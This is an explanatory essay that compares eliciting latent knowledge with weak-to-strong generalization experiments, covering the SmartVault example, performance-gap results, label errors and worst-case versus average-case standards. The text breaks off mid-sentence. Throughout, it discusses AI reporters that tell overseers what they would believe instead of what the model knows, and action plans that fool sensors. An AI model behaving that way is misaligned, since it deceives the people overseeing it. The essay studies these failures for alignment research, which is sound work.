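# Weak-to-strong generalization as an average-case version of eliciting latent knowledge

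## What are eliciting latent knowledge and weak-to-strong generalization?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, even on questions where no human can check the answer. Weak-to-strong generalization is a line of experiments, begun at OpenAI in 2023, in which researchers train a large language model on labels from a much smaller one and measure how far the large model outperforms the small one. Both are motivated by a worry about how developers mostly steer today's models, which is by rewarding outputs that people judge to be good. This works only while people can judge correctly. A model that has learned more about the world than its overseers might learn to give the answers they would accept instead of the ones it knows to be true.

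ELK began as theory and uses a worst-case standard: a training method fails if anyone can describe one plausible case in which it produces a dishonest model. Weak-to-strong experiments report averages over tasks and models. Weak-to-strong generalization could therefore be read as an average-case version of ELK, but whether that reading is correct depends on the details of both setups.

### The diamond and the camera

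*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI alignment theory group, sets out the problem. Its running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI operates them. The AI is built around a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People rate predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for the action sequence whose predicted footage gets the highest rating from that model.

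Many candidate sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Some keep the diamond safe, while others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. The resulting footage can look just as good, so the search can select these sequences too. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them because extra sensors may stop working against sophisticated enough plans and would commit the owner to an arms race with their own security system.

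Their alternative is to add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" If the predictor correctly forecasts that a doctored camera will keep showing a diamond, the computation behind that forecast must reflect the doctoring somewhere, so the reporter could draw on it to answer. The hard part is getting the reporter to use the computation in the right way. To see what could go wrong, we need some picture of what the predictor computes.

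Christiano and colleagues pick a simple case in which the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net, or Bayesian network, is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from A to B means that the probability of B depends on A. Each variable has a rule that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. Together, the rules determine the probability of every combination of values for all the variables. Reasoning with the net means fixing the observed variables at their observed values and calculating how probable each value of the other variables is.

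Three variables are enough to show how a sensible person gets fooled. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a theft happens 1 time in 100, that a thief manages to fake the picture perfectly 1 time in 100, and that the camera otherwise shows the truth. The footage shows a diamond. Then

$$P(\text{diamond in room} \mid \text{footage shows diamond}) = \frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.01} \approx 0.9999$$

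The owner concludes that the diamond is there, which is reasonable given what the owner can see. The predictor's net is far larger and captures what complicated action sequences do. When the actions amount to hanging a picture of a diamond in front of the camera and taking the real one, the predictor's net assigns most of its probability to that having happened.

Now put the question "Is the diamond in the room?" to two different reporters.

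The direct translator maps the predictor's variables onto the human's. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, but none for "the diamond". The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond among the points and sets the human's variable to the value that covers that spot. Here the diamond is in the robber's pack, so the translator answers that it is not in the SmartVault, whatever the footage shows.

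The human simulator takes much less from the predictor. It uses only what a person reviewing the case would have, which is the earlier footage, the action sequence and the predicted footage. It then runs the human's inference on this material, gets a probability of about 0.9999, and answers yes. The predictor has already inferred that there is a fake picture and a thief, but the human simulator doesn't use this information. Christiano and colleagues say that the direct translator fills in what the human *should* believe, while the human simulator fills in what the human *would* believe.

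The obvious training method is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything it does, then have them answer questions about what happened and train the reporter on their answers, hoping that it generalizes to harder cases. This method doesn't distinguish between the two reporters. The data may include some tampering, but only the clumsy kind that anyone would spot, so what the human believes is true on every training example and the two reporters get identical scores. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better than the truthful reporter because it reproduces those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, partly because the problem already looks hard without them.

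The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges in its 2021 report that a real neural network is not a tidy Bayes net. It argues that the clean case is still a fair test, because it would be odd for a method to work on messy networks and fail on clean ones. ARC also concedes that it cannot say in general what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. In *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, it called this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty. ARC no longer pursues most of the solutions that the 2021 report explored, according to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, but people still use the report's statement of the problem.

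### What counts as knowing

Christiano and colleagues work on narrow ELK, which covers only straightforward questions on which the model's wrong answer is unambiguously wrong, such as whether a thief has stolen a diamond by quickly swapping it for a fake. It excludes questions with no clear answer, such as whether replacing a diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years counts as theft.

Narrow ELK does not require the model to explain things for which people have no concepts, either. If tiny machines in Bob's neurons make him say "7" when Alice asks for a random number, a reporter can acceptably attribute his answer to chance, since people had no deeper account of the choice to begin with. But if a machine has taken over the part of Bob's brain that recalls facts, and it makes him say that Paris is the capital of France, then people's usual explanation, that he learned the answer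 in school, is false. Christiano and colleagues think that narrow ELK may be enough for safety, because people who can reliably tell whether they are really safe can leave the harder questions to their wiser future selves.

The model with a truthful reporter should also take about as much computation to train and run as the model without one, and it should predict about as well. Otherwise developers would have a reason to leave the reporter out.

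Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a model "knows", but they use a set of informal tests when they want to show that a training method has failed. Suppose a model gives answer A to a question when A′ would have been better. To argue that the model knew better, one must first show that the question is plainly about something in the outside world, with effects that people can observe and roughly understand, and that A and A′ are very different answers. The model must also be able to predict how people talk about the thing, including in hypothetical cases, so that a misunderstanding can't explain its answer.

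The most demanding tests concern the model's computation. Some feature of it must reliably track the thing in question, and this tracking must be part of why the model does well at its original training task. The tracking must also contribute to the model's performance on the specific input in dispute. The SmartVault case passes these tests. When a predictor correctly forecasts a picture of the diamond in place after a theft, it gets the forecast right because something in its computation tracks the fake picture. Otherwise, it would have forecast an empty pedestal.

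None of these conditions is meant to be necessary for knowledge, and people make the final judgement about whether a model knows something. This is less evasive than it may seem, because the failures that Christiano and colleagues describe are all blatant. They expect the field to have made a lot of progress by the time anyone can seriously dispute whether a model "really knew" something.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since given a formal definition of ELK in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the environment as a diagram of causes and effects and call a variable latent if the people asking the questions cannot observe it. In their example, an AI reads weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine. Developers can reward correct answers about the temperature, but they cannot check answers about the sunshine. Friedl and colleagues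 define a solution to ELK as a training strategy that produces a model that stays capable when conditions shift, can answer questions about any variable, and honestly reports its beliefs. They prove that feedback which depends only on a model's behaviour cannot guarantee such a result, even if the feedback is always correct.

### A weak model as the teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had no superhuman model to study, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* they used a weak model to stand in for the human and a stronger model to stand in for the superhuman one. They present this setup as a general way to study problems like ELK empirically, across a wide range of tasks. OpenAI used ELK's vocabulary in its announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), writing that strong models do not need to learn new tasks from scratch and that researchers "just need to elicit their latent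 knowledge".

A strong model trained on a weak model's labels might learn to reproduce them, including the errors. Researchers hope that pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, has already made the strong model able to do the task well, so that even poor labels are enough to indicate which task is intended.

Each experiment takes three training runs.

1. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels a fresh set of examples, mistakes included.
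2. They fine-tune a large pretrained model on the supervisor's labels and nothing else. This is the strong student.
3. They fine-tune the same large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The ceiling is where this setup deals with the awkward word. Burns and colleagues intend it to stand for "everything the strong model knows" about the task, so a measured accuracy takes the place of the informal tests for knowledge. They then ask how much of the distance from supervisor to ceiling the student covers, and call the answer the performance gap recovered (PGR):

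$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}$$

If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0. PGR does not show which of the supervisor's errors the student has avoided, and this weakness matters a lot for any comparison with ELK.

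The models all came from the GPT-4 family, in sizes that span seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. (GPT-2 is not among them, so "a GPT-2-level supervisor" means a small member of the family with roughly that ability.) Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task:

- Language: 22 standard datasets on ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and the like, all turned into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice item, for instance, becomes a series of questions about whether each candidate answer is correct. Guessing gets 50%.
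- Chess: puzzles from the website lichess.org. The model sees the moves that led to a position and has to produce the best next move. The supervisor trains on 50,000 puzzles and the student on another 50,000.
- Reward modeling: given two replies to a ChatGPT user, predict which one a human rater preferred. Developers use models of this kind to score a chatbot's outputs while they train it. The "true" labels here are themselves human judgements, which is not the case for the best move in a chess puzzle.

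The main results come from naive fine-tuning, which means ordinary training on the weak labels. Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing of sizes. On the language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. That figure, from the paper's introduction, is loose, since Burns and colleagues also give a median PGR of only about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. In chess, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It was higher with larger supervisors, exceeding 40% in some cases where the student was not much bigger than the supervisor, but for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. Reward modeling had the worst results, with students usually recovering roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. Burns and colleagues took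 this as a sign that training on human feedback would scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

Those results are from 2023, on models that have long since been surpassed, but PGR is still the standard measure. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used it with two small open Qwen models, a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and got a PGR of 0.23 at best. A team of nine Claude agents, given the same problem, reached 0.97 within five days. Wen and colleagues then tried another of the agents' ideas, which had scored 0.78 on the small models, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training infrastructure. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise.

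## Is a student that copies its supervisor's errors a human simulator?

A strong student that reproduces its supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, fails in the same way as ELK's human simulator. Both answer as their overseer would, even though they could do better. If we accept this match, the other parts of the two setups correspond as follows.

| ELK | Weak-to-strong experiment |
|---|---|
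| Human who labels the training answers | Weak supervisor |
| Predictor | Pretrained strong model |
| Reporter | Strong student, after fine-tuning on weak labels |
| Direct translator | A student that reaches the strong ceiling |
| Human simulator | A student that predicts the label its supervisor would give |

Burns and colleagues make the comparison in the table's last row themselves. They describe a student that fails by predicting how the weak supervisor would have classified each example, and they connect this to ELK's worry that models trained on human answers will imitate what a person would say. In a footnote to an appendix on students that can copy very easily, they write that imitating the weak model is "also known as learning the 'human simulator'". They never list the other rows, but they treat the pretrained model as holding the knowledge and the ceiling as the measure of it.

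A small language model that reads a science question and gets it wrong is in much the same position as ELK's human, who has the predictor's inputs and lacks only the ability to work out what a complicated action sequence does. This similarity holds even though ELK's human is misled by a doctored camera, while the weak supervisor reads the same question as the student.

The match in the reporter row is looser. ELK requires the predictor to stay good at prediction after a reporter is added, whereas the weak-to-strong experiments fine-tune the whole strong model without requiring it to stay good at its original task. This difference probably matters little, because Burns and colleagues also froze both models and trained only a linear probe on each, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. Accuracy was lower, but the trends were similar.

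A student that reaches the strong ceiling is as accurate as a direct translator would be, but it may not be one. A direct translator reports what the predictor believes, even when the predictor is wrong. The strong ceiling is only an accuracy, and two models can have the same accuracy while failing on different questions, so the student's errors may differ from the predictor's.

### A problem, a phenomenon or a method

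People disagree about whether "weak-to-strong generalization" names a problem, and only a problem can be the average case of another problem. Burns and colleagues introduce the term for a phenomenon in which strong models outperform the weak models that supervise them. They call the problem of how a weak supervisor can oversee a much smarter model "weak-to-strong learning". In an appendix, though, they also describe "weak-to-strong techniques" as part of a plan for aligning superhuman systems.

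Later writers have described weak-to-strong generalization in all of these ways. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*, describe it as the problem of using weaker feedback to train a stronger model, and prove that a solution is possible "by eliciting latent knowledge" from pretrained language models. The wording is ELK's, but a proof that elicitation is possible is a weaker result than a training method that works however the predictor thinks. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* treats it as a phenomenon and warns of important disanalogies between existing experiments and real alignment.

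Others use "weak-to-strong generalization" to mean a family of methods. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes "techniques" for fine-tuning a strong model so that it generalizes well from weak supervision. In *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, Radhakrishnan and colleagues treat such techniques and scalable oversight as separate approaches to the same problem. Scalable oversight strengthens the overseer so that the labels get better. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, lists weak-to-strong generalization as a research agenda with between 2 and 20 full-time workers and gives its target case as "Average Case".

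Jan Leike, one of Burns's co-authors, also presents weak-to-strong generalization as an approach in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. In his example, people train a large model on questions they can answer and hope it will generalize the concept "truth" to questions they can't. Christiano and colleagues start from almost exactly this baseline and reject it, because a human simulator would pass the same training.

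"Weak-to-strong generalization" can refer to a method, a phenomenon or a problem. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* already contains a counterexample to the simplest form of the method. The phenomenon is evidence about how today's models behave when trained on a weaker supervisor's labels. Only the problem, which is to get a strong model to answer as well as it can when its labels come from someone weaker, can sensibly be called an average-case version of ELK. The two problems still differ in several ways, some of which make the experiments harder than ELK and some easier.

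### Labels that contain mistakes

In ELK's baseline, the direct translator and the human simulator fit the training answers equally well because those answers contain no errors. Weak labels contain many errors, and whether these favor the human simulator depends on the kind of error.

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. If the errors are systematic, for example because the supervisor misreads every double negative, a student that has learned to reproduce them matches all 1,000 labels, while a truthful student matches only 800, so training favours the student that copies. If the errors are random, the student cannot predict which labels will be wrong. Its best guess at each label is then the true answer, and no student would be expected to match more than about 800 labels on 1,000 new questions.

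Christiano and colleagues say that learning the direct translator in some sense requires zero systematic error. They expect that a training method that already favored the direct translator would tolerate a few mistakes, but not many. If the direct translator took 10,000 examples to train, the tolerable error rate would be well below 1 in 10,000. A weak supervisor that is right 60% of the time makes about 4,000 mistakes in 10,000 labels. Burns and colleagues note that a weak model's errors depend on the input, which makes them much harder to deal with than uniform noise. They also note that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly.

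In theory, this difference makes the experiments harder than ELK's baseline, so it is surprising that students beat their supervisors at all. They do so partly because researchers train them briefly on limited data. The post *weak to strong*, from the open research group EleutherAI, points out that the effect depends on the student not fitting its labels too well, since it could fit them better by also modelling the supervisor's errors.

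A LessWrong post of November 2025, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences cannot predict the typos and learns roughly what a corrected book would have taught. The post also gives a small example in which a larger model cannot represent everything a smaller one can, including its errors. A teacher gives even odds to two hypotheses, that a coin always lands heads and that it always lands tails. Drawing each of its labels independently gives a random mixture of heads and tails. A student that has both hypotheses but no hypothesis of a fair coin cannot match this mixture. A commenter objected that such a teacher would really produce all heads or all tails, and the post itself describes independent draws as a drastic simplification. The example suggests that the student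 may have to be much stronger than the teacher before it can copy the teacher exactly. The post nevertheless predicts that the student will copy the teacher once the gap between them is large enough and the student has enough data.

Burns and colleagues use the term "imitation saliency" for how easily a student can copy its supervisor. They suspect that it is lower in their experiments than it will be for future models that predict people very well. In ELK, the predictor may already contain a good model of human behaviour, which a reporter could reuse. Christiano and colleagues give this little weight, because a reporter could also learn to simulate people from scratch.

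The experiments also leave out a difficulty in ELK, which is moving from easy training cases to ones that no human could have labelled. In the main weak-to-strong experiments, the test questions come from the same datasets as the training questions, so the student has seen labels for hard questions, even if many of them were wrong. Burns and colleagues treat generalizing from easy to hard questions as a separate setup, and say it is unclear which setup is more relevant to supervising superhuman models.

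### What the strong model knows

ELK's tests for knowledge apply to the predictor's own computation, whereas the strong ceiling comes from a model that researchers fine-tuned on true labels. If the model learned anything new from those labels, that knowledge is counted as something it "knew" before fine-tuning.

This can make the experiments harder than ELK. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, but that the pretrained model's own knowledge is enough for only 75%. The other 15 points come from what it learned from the true labels. A student that reported everything the pretrained model knew would have a PGR of

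$$\frac{75 - 60}{90 - 60} = 0.5$$

although in ELK's terms it would be a flawless direct translator.

It is hard to say how much fine-tuning teaches a model. Burns and colleagues compared it with prompting on seven of the language tasks. For the largest models, putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks. Five examples can't teach a model much science or ethics, so in those cases most of the ceiling must reflect what it had learned in pretraining. Smaller models did poorly with prompts, which could mean that they knew less or that prompting was a bad way to elicit what they knew.

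Their linear probes leave a similar doubt. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on true labels averaged 72%, against 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. The ten-point gap may be knowledge that a linear probe cannot read, or something that fine-tuning added. When Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe on true ones, accuracy rose to 78%. Fine-tuning on even poor labels evidently changes the network so that the right answers are easier to read. ELK's reporter would not get this help, because it normally has to work with the predictor's computation unchanged.

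A student can also learn facts from its supervisor. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) split the test questions into four groups, by whether the weak supervisor was right and whether the strong model fine-tuned on true labels was right, and measured the student's accuracy in each. If only the strong model is right, a student that answers correctly must be drawing on the strong model's own abilities. If only the supervisor is right, the student more likely learned the answer from the supervisor. They found that elicitation plays an important part in the gains, but that knowledge passed on by the supervisor also contributes significantly. They conclude that the real upper limit on the student's accuracy is well above the usual strong ceiling, because a student could in principle combine what both models know.

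This second source of gains contaminates the comparison with ELK. Christiano and colleagues consider a case in which a human operator thinks of a trick that fools even the predictor. The direct translator answers wrongly in that case, as it should, because it reports what the predictor believes. A weak-to-strong student that answers correctly in such a case has raised its PGR by learning something, which makes the experiment easier than ELK. The ceiling can therefore be wrong in both directions, and a single PGR cannot show which error is larger.

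### Questions that people can already answer

ELK concerns questions beyond human understanding, but people can easily answer most of the questions in the weak-to-strong experiments, and people wrote or checked most of the answers.

Many of these questions probably also appeared in the strong models' pretraining data, a problem Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. They think it highly likely that GPT-4's training text contains questions similar to the simple science questions in SciQ, one of their language datasets. Other tasks may have appeared in online forums or in slightly different wording. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might never have appeared in any text, because the model worked it out, and Burns and colleagues expect such knowledge to be harder to elicit. They also suspect that leakage inflates the results of prompting more than those of fine-tuning, since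 prompting works best on tasks likely to appear in pretraining text. If so, the good results with five examples make elicitation look easier than it will be.

All of this makes the experiments easier than ELK and affects what the table's last two rows mean. Where the answer key records what competent people think, a student could get most of the way to the ceiling by answering as a well-informed person would instead of copying the weak supervisor. In ELK's terms, it would still be a human simulator, but of a better-informed human. The LessWrong post reaches a similar view by a different argument. If fine-tuning works by making the strong model act like the closest thing in its pretraining data, then the best performance in that data should be roughly the limit, which in many domains is the best human performance. A student that exceeded this limit would need some other explanation, such as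 a helpful bias in the network's architecture.

A student that copies its supervisor's errors behaves like a human simulator, but a student that avoids those errors isn't necessarily a direct translator. Chess is a partial exception, because the position determines the best move regardless of what people think.

Burns and colleagues partly answer the leakage problem with an experiment on image models. Their supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The strong models were networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images alone, so they had never been given the name of anything in a picture and cannot be prompted with a question. The task was to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of images sorted into 1,000 categories. AlexNet labelled 40,000 of them. Burns and colleagues used those labels to train linear probes on the frozen DINO networks,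 then tested the probes on 10,000 other images.

| Strong model | AlexNet's accuracy | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO, ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

(ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8 are two network designs. The second gives the better student but the lower PGR, because its ceiling is so much higher.)

This is good evidence that weak-to-strong generalization does not depend on the strong model having seen people give the right answers. The experiment is also the one that most resembles ELK's original picture, since a small reporter reads a frozen model that acquired its knowledge by other means. But anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a dog, so the task is well within human understanding. Copying AlexNet's particular mistakes was probably also difficult, since nothing in DINO's pretraining trained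 it to represent them.

### Two models with the same concepts

A direct translator has to find human concepts in the predictor's computation, but the predictor may not use anything like those concepts. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things someone uses to describe the world. They give an example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change by fixed rules at each step. The predictor tracks individual cells, but the humans in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They explain the changing totals with a short list of objects, one of which has size 5 and moves diagonally.

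Suppose someone asks how likely one of these objects is to be at a certain place at a certain time. The direct translator looks for the object's cell pattern in each history that the predictor treats as possible, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it. The human simulator reduces each history to block totals and computes what a human would infer from them. The translator must store the full cell pattern of every object, while the simulator needs only the humans' rules for how objects behave. If the objects are large enough, the translator can be more complicated than the simulator, and training that favors simple solutions would then produce the simulator.

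Real mismatches could be messier. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that uses unfamiliar principles of sociology to make long-range forecasts without representing what any individual believes. They worry most about predictors whose workings people would not recognise as concepts at all.

When the human concept is itself mistaken, it isn't obvious what a good translation would be. In another of their examples, people believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should presumably say that there was miasma, because people use the word for a pattern that has a real cause. If a terrorist poisoned the guests, it should say that there was none, even if the symptoms look the same. Christiano and colleagues would not count a wrong answer here as a failure of narrow ELK, since people's idea of miasma is too vague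 to determine the right answer.

In the main weak-to-strong experiments, there is probably little to translate between the student's concepts and the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues took both models from a single family with the same general architecture and pretraining data, so whatever either model understands by a "correct answer" it learned largely from the same human text. That would make the experiments easier than ELK in the part of the problem that *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* presents as central. Burns and colleagues explicitly list, among the assumptions behind their alignment plan, that the concepts people care about will be natural enough to a future superhuman model for elicitation to be feasible. ELK's worst-case standard does not allow that assumption.

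The image experiment goes a little further, because AlexNet and the DINO networks differ in both design and training. But a linear probe trained on true labels reaches 74.9% accuracy on ImageNet, so DINO had already learned something close to many of its categories without labels. This is encouraging if future models do the same, but it means the experiment contains no severe mismatch either.

Similarity between the models also has a drawback. Goel and colleagues found that the more alike the supervisor and the initial student were, the less the student gained from weak-to-strong training, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this is because similar models also tend to be similar in accuracy, which leaves the student less to gain. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, which was still statistically significant. Where both models make the same mistakes, the student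 has no better answer of its own to fall back on, so it can't improve on its supervisor there, even though shared concepts may help it identify the intended task.

The LessWrong post suggests a way to include mismatched concepts in weak-to-strong learning. Schools teach that electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun, and students learn something useful from this wrong model before they move on to quantum mechanics. A stronger learner could benefit from a weak supervisor in the same way, but ordinary training treats the supervisor's labels as facts about the world, which eventually leads the learner to imitate the supervisor. The post proposes treating each label as limited evidence, so that a label might double the odds of a claim without making it certain. The total influence of all the labels would stay below a fixed bound, however many the supervisor produced. The formal details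 are unfinished, and the post acknowledges that the proposal offers no extra hope of superhuman performance.

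## What is given up by testing average cases instead of searching for counterexamples?

One plausible failure rules out a training method in ELK, whereas a method in the weak-to-strong experiments can get thousands of questions wrong and still count as progress if its mean score beats the previous method's.

### The builder–breaker game

Christiano and colleagues look for failures by playing a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker tries to describe a situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. The obvious way to train the SmartVault's reporter, on people's answers about events they fully understand, makes a complete round:

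1. The builder proposes the method and hopes that a reporter trained on simple events will stay honest about complicated ones.
2. The breaker picks a test case, meaning a way that the predictor and the people might think. Here both use Bayes nets, but different ones.
3. The builder names the reporter that training should produce in this case, which is the direct translator.
4. The breaker names a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The human simulator will do, since it gets every training question right.
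5. The builder can now argue that the breaker's story is implausible, for instance by asking for more and more detail until a contradiction turns up.

The breaker wins this round even if the builder objects that real networks are not tidy Bayes nets. Under the rules, a method has to work on any predictor that is logically consistent and physically possible, however unlikely, and a predictor that reasons this way is both. The builder therefore needs a new method. If the objection had succeeded, the breaker would have needed a new test case.

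Objections do sometimes succeed, at least for a while. Paul Christiano's *My research methodology*, from earlier in 2021, applies the same way of working to AI alignment in general. One of its failure stories involves an AI that predicts the world by simulating it at the level of atoms. The story turned out to be impossible, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and would have to be in the simulation too. Christiano then repaired it by pointing out that the AI does not need to simulate atoms, since the same trouble arises if it thinks in terms that are lower-level than ours, or simply alien.

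To win, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. ARC's informal tests for knowledge describe what such an argument should cover. The breaker doesn't have to build the model or show that anyone will build it.

Both sides can stay vague for a long time. The breaker starts by attacking a whole family of methods, and the builder fills in details only if that attack stalls. But either side should be able to get more precise if pressed, much as a mathematician can leave out steps of a proof that others could fill in. Christiano and colleagues hope the game will end either with a method that seems to work on paper and is ready for experiments, or with a test case that defeats every method anyone can think of and makes people doubt that ELK is possible.

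In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered the public between $5,000 and $50,000, in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, for a method that handled every known counterexample, even if a new one would break it. ARC also explained that the "breaker", who looks for a counterexample, usually finds one by supposing that the model "gets what you train for" and picks whatever output minimizes the training loss. ARC suspected that better data would not be enough, and that the loss would have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as on its answers. Friedl and colleagues later proved that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest model, which supports ARC's suspicion.

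### Why ARC insists on the worst case

ARC's case for this standard is mostly about timing. A method that relies on people outsmarting the AI could stop working very soon after the AI overtakes them. Warning signs might not appear until the danger is close, and if AI is improving quickly, nobody will have time to invent a replacement. Christiano and colleagues therefore want methods that work however large models become and whatever they learn.

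They also think the harder goal may be easier to work on. Thinking of one way for an algorithm to fail takes less effort than finding out how it usually behaves, and they can try many methods on paper in the time it would take to implement one. Working on paper also lets them study models that don't exist yet, which matters if today's models are too weak to show the problem.

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, compares worst-case reasoning to cryptography in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). Someone designing a cipher assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message. This is usually false, but a cipher that is secure under that assumption works whether or not anyone is listening, whereas one designed without it may fail when a message is intercepted.

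None of this shows that a worst-case solution exists. In the 2021 report, Christiano gives odds of perhaps 50% that ELK is solvable in the worst case, and 25% that major progress would change the picture within a year, though not all of his coauthors shared these estimates. In *My research methodology*, he gives 25–50% for a broader goal, an alignment strategy for which nobody can tell a plausible story of serious failure. He says the optimism behind these figures rests largely on intuition, and he would count a clear account of why the problem can't be solved as a good consolation prize.

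### The two standards, written out

Suppose that a training method $T$ might produce any of a set $\mathcal{M}(T)$ of models, each consisting of a predictor $p$ and a reporter $r$. Let $K(p)$ be the set of straightforward questions whose answers $p$ knows, where a question includes the situation it is about. Let $h(p,r,q)$ be 1 if the reporter answers question $q$ honestly and 0 if it gives an answer that the predictor knows to be worse than another. The worst-case standard is then

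$$\forall (p,r) \in \mathcal{M}(T),\quad \forall q \in K(p):\quad h(p,r,q) = 1$$

In words, for every model that training might produce and every question whose answer its predictor knows, the reporter is honest. The breaker refutes this by finding a single exception:

$$\exists (p,r) \in \mathcal{M}(T),\quad \exists q \in K(p):\quad h(p,r,q) = 0$$

An average-case standard needs only a high enough mean over the models $m$, tasks $t$ and inputs $x$ that someone has actually sampled:

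$$\operatorname*{mean}_{m}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{t}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ h(m,t,x) \geq c$$

The threshold $c$ might be 0.95 or the score of the best earlier method. Even a perfect mean of 1 would show only that the method works on the sample, while the worst-case standard also requires it to work on models that nobody has trained. The weak-to-strong experiments also replace $h$ with accuracy, so a student that truthfully reports a mistaken belief gets no credit for honesty.

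The three means can go wrong in different ways, so it is worth taking them separately.

An average over test inputs hides which inputs a reporter fails on. Suppose two reporters are each dishonest on 1 test question in 1,000. The first fails at random. The second is dishonest whenever someone has tampered with the camera, which is the case in 1 in 1,000 test questions. Both have the same average, but if the system is later used where half the situations involve tampering, the first reporter's failure rate stays at 1 in 1,000 and the second's rises to 50%.

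In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC raises a similar concern about failures so rare that a billion runs of the model might not produce one. If the chance of failure is one in a billion per run, a billion independent runs will miss it about 37% of the time. These failures matter because a change in the inputs can make them much more common. Hilton describes this as a concern with worst-case rather than average-case behaviour.

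A mean over tasks depends on which tasks researchers choose. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the largest student recovered very roughly half of the gap on language tasks, while students typically recovered about a tenth in reward modeling. The mean of those two figures is 30%, which is far from both and would rise if someone added more language datasets. Burns and colleagues partly address this by reporting each kind of task separately, but their language results still pool 22 datasets. A more basic limitation is that researchers can only score tasks for which they have an answer key, so the mean excludes the questions ELK is about, which no human can check.

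Averaging over models can hide differences between them. Suppose a developer trains ten models with the same method and tests them on questions that would fool a person. Nine are always honest, and the tenth always answers as the fooled person would. Someone who deploys one of these models has a 10% chance of picking the one that gets all such questions wrong. But the mean score is 90%, the same as if each model got a random tenth of the questions wrong. Pooling models of different sizes can also hide a trend. In chess, the performance gap recovered (PGR) for each supervisor fell as the student grew, so a mean over all the students would be too optimistic about the largest ones, which are the most like the future models that people worry about.

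Still, an average over models can measure something real. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes ordinary training from situations where something is actively searching for a flaw. Ordinary training does not search for a model that will betray its developers, so if half of the models it might find are fine, the developers have an even chance of getting a good one. They therefore need to know how common the bad models are, not just that some exist. (Training can still favour bad models for other reasons, such as systematic errors in the labels.) When something is actively searching for the flaw, its rarity hardly matters, and Shlegeris agrees with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in rejecting the argument that things will probably be fine because only a small share of an AI's possible actions would be disastrous.

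### A search over 5,000 plans

The SmartVault involves a search of this kind, because it considers many plans and carries out the one with the best rating. Call a plan a fooling plan if it loses the diamond while the reporter answers that the diamond is safe. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that:

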